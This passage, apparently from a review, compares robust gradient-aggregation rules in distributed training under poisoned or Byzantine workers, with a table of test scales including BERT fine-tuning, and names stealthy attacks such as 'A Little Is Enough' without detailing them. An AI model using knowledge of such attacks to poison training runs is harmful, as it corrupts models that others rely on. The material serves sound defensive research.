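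Capped weighting might lose less accuracy than a rule that must drop workers, because it can keep them all. Suppose ten workers send gradients of length 1 in ten perpendicular directions, and one of them is poisoned. Equal weights give a spectral norm of 1/10, which is lower than the 1/9 from dropping any one worker, so the server returns the plain average, with an error of 0.105. A rule that must drop one worker has an error of 0.157 if it drops an honest one.

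Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the result to networks without a server, where each worker averages its neighbours' models. The weights come from the links in the network, not from the gradients, so the method is unrelated to capped weighting. The weighted mean's error depends on the poisoned share of the whole network, while the error of the best robust rules depends on the largest poisoned share around any honest worker. In one test, that largest share was one third, although only a tenth of the network was poisoned.

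The weighted mean was the best rule in that test when workers had very different data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, it did slightly worse than one robust rule, and it did worse than the robust rules when workers had similar or moderately different data. If a server combines all the gradients, the two shares are equal, so only the advantage from very different data remains. Neither paper tested a rule based on the covariance, and both results depend on a limit on A, which a Byzantine worker can exceed at will.

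### The scale of the tests

| Study | Workers | Corrupted share | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 20% | small convolutional network |
| Choudhary and colleagues | 100 | 1 to 20% | convolutional network, 1.7 million parameters |
| Lee and colleagues | 100 for images, 20 for text | up to about 33% | BERT, 134 million parameters |
| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | 10 | mostly 10% | small convolutional network |
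| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | 10 to 30 | 3 to 30% | ResNet-34, an image classifier |

Large language models have between ten billion and a trillion parameters, at least 70 times as many as BERT. The BERT test only fine-tuned a pretrained model, and no study in the table trained a large model from scratch with corrupted workers.

The experiments also leave out the version of capped weighting with the strongest guarantee, which computes weights from whole gradients. Zhu, Choudhary and Lee's groups tested filtering and multiplicative weights, both applied to blocks of the gradient, and RandEigen, which has no cap. Zhu's and Choudhary's groups gave all workers similar data, so it is unclear how well the spectral methods work when honest workers have dissimilar data. None of the three groups tested "A Little Is Enough" or copying, two attacks that corrupted workers can carry out while looking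 honest.
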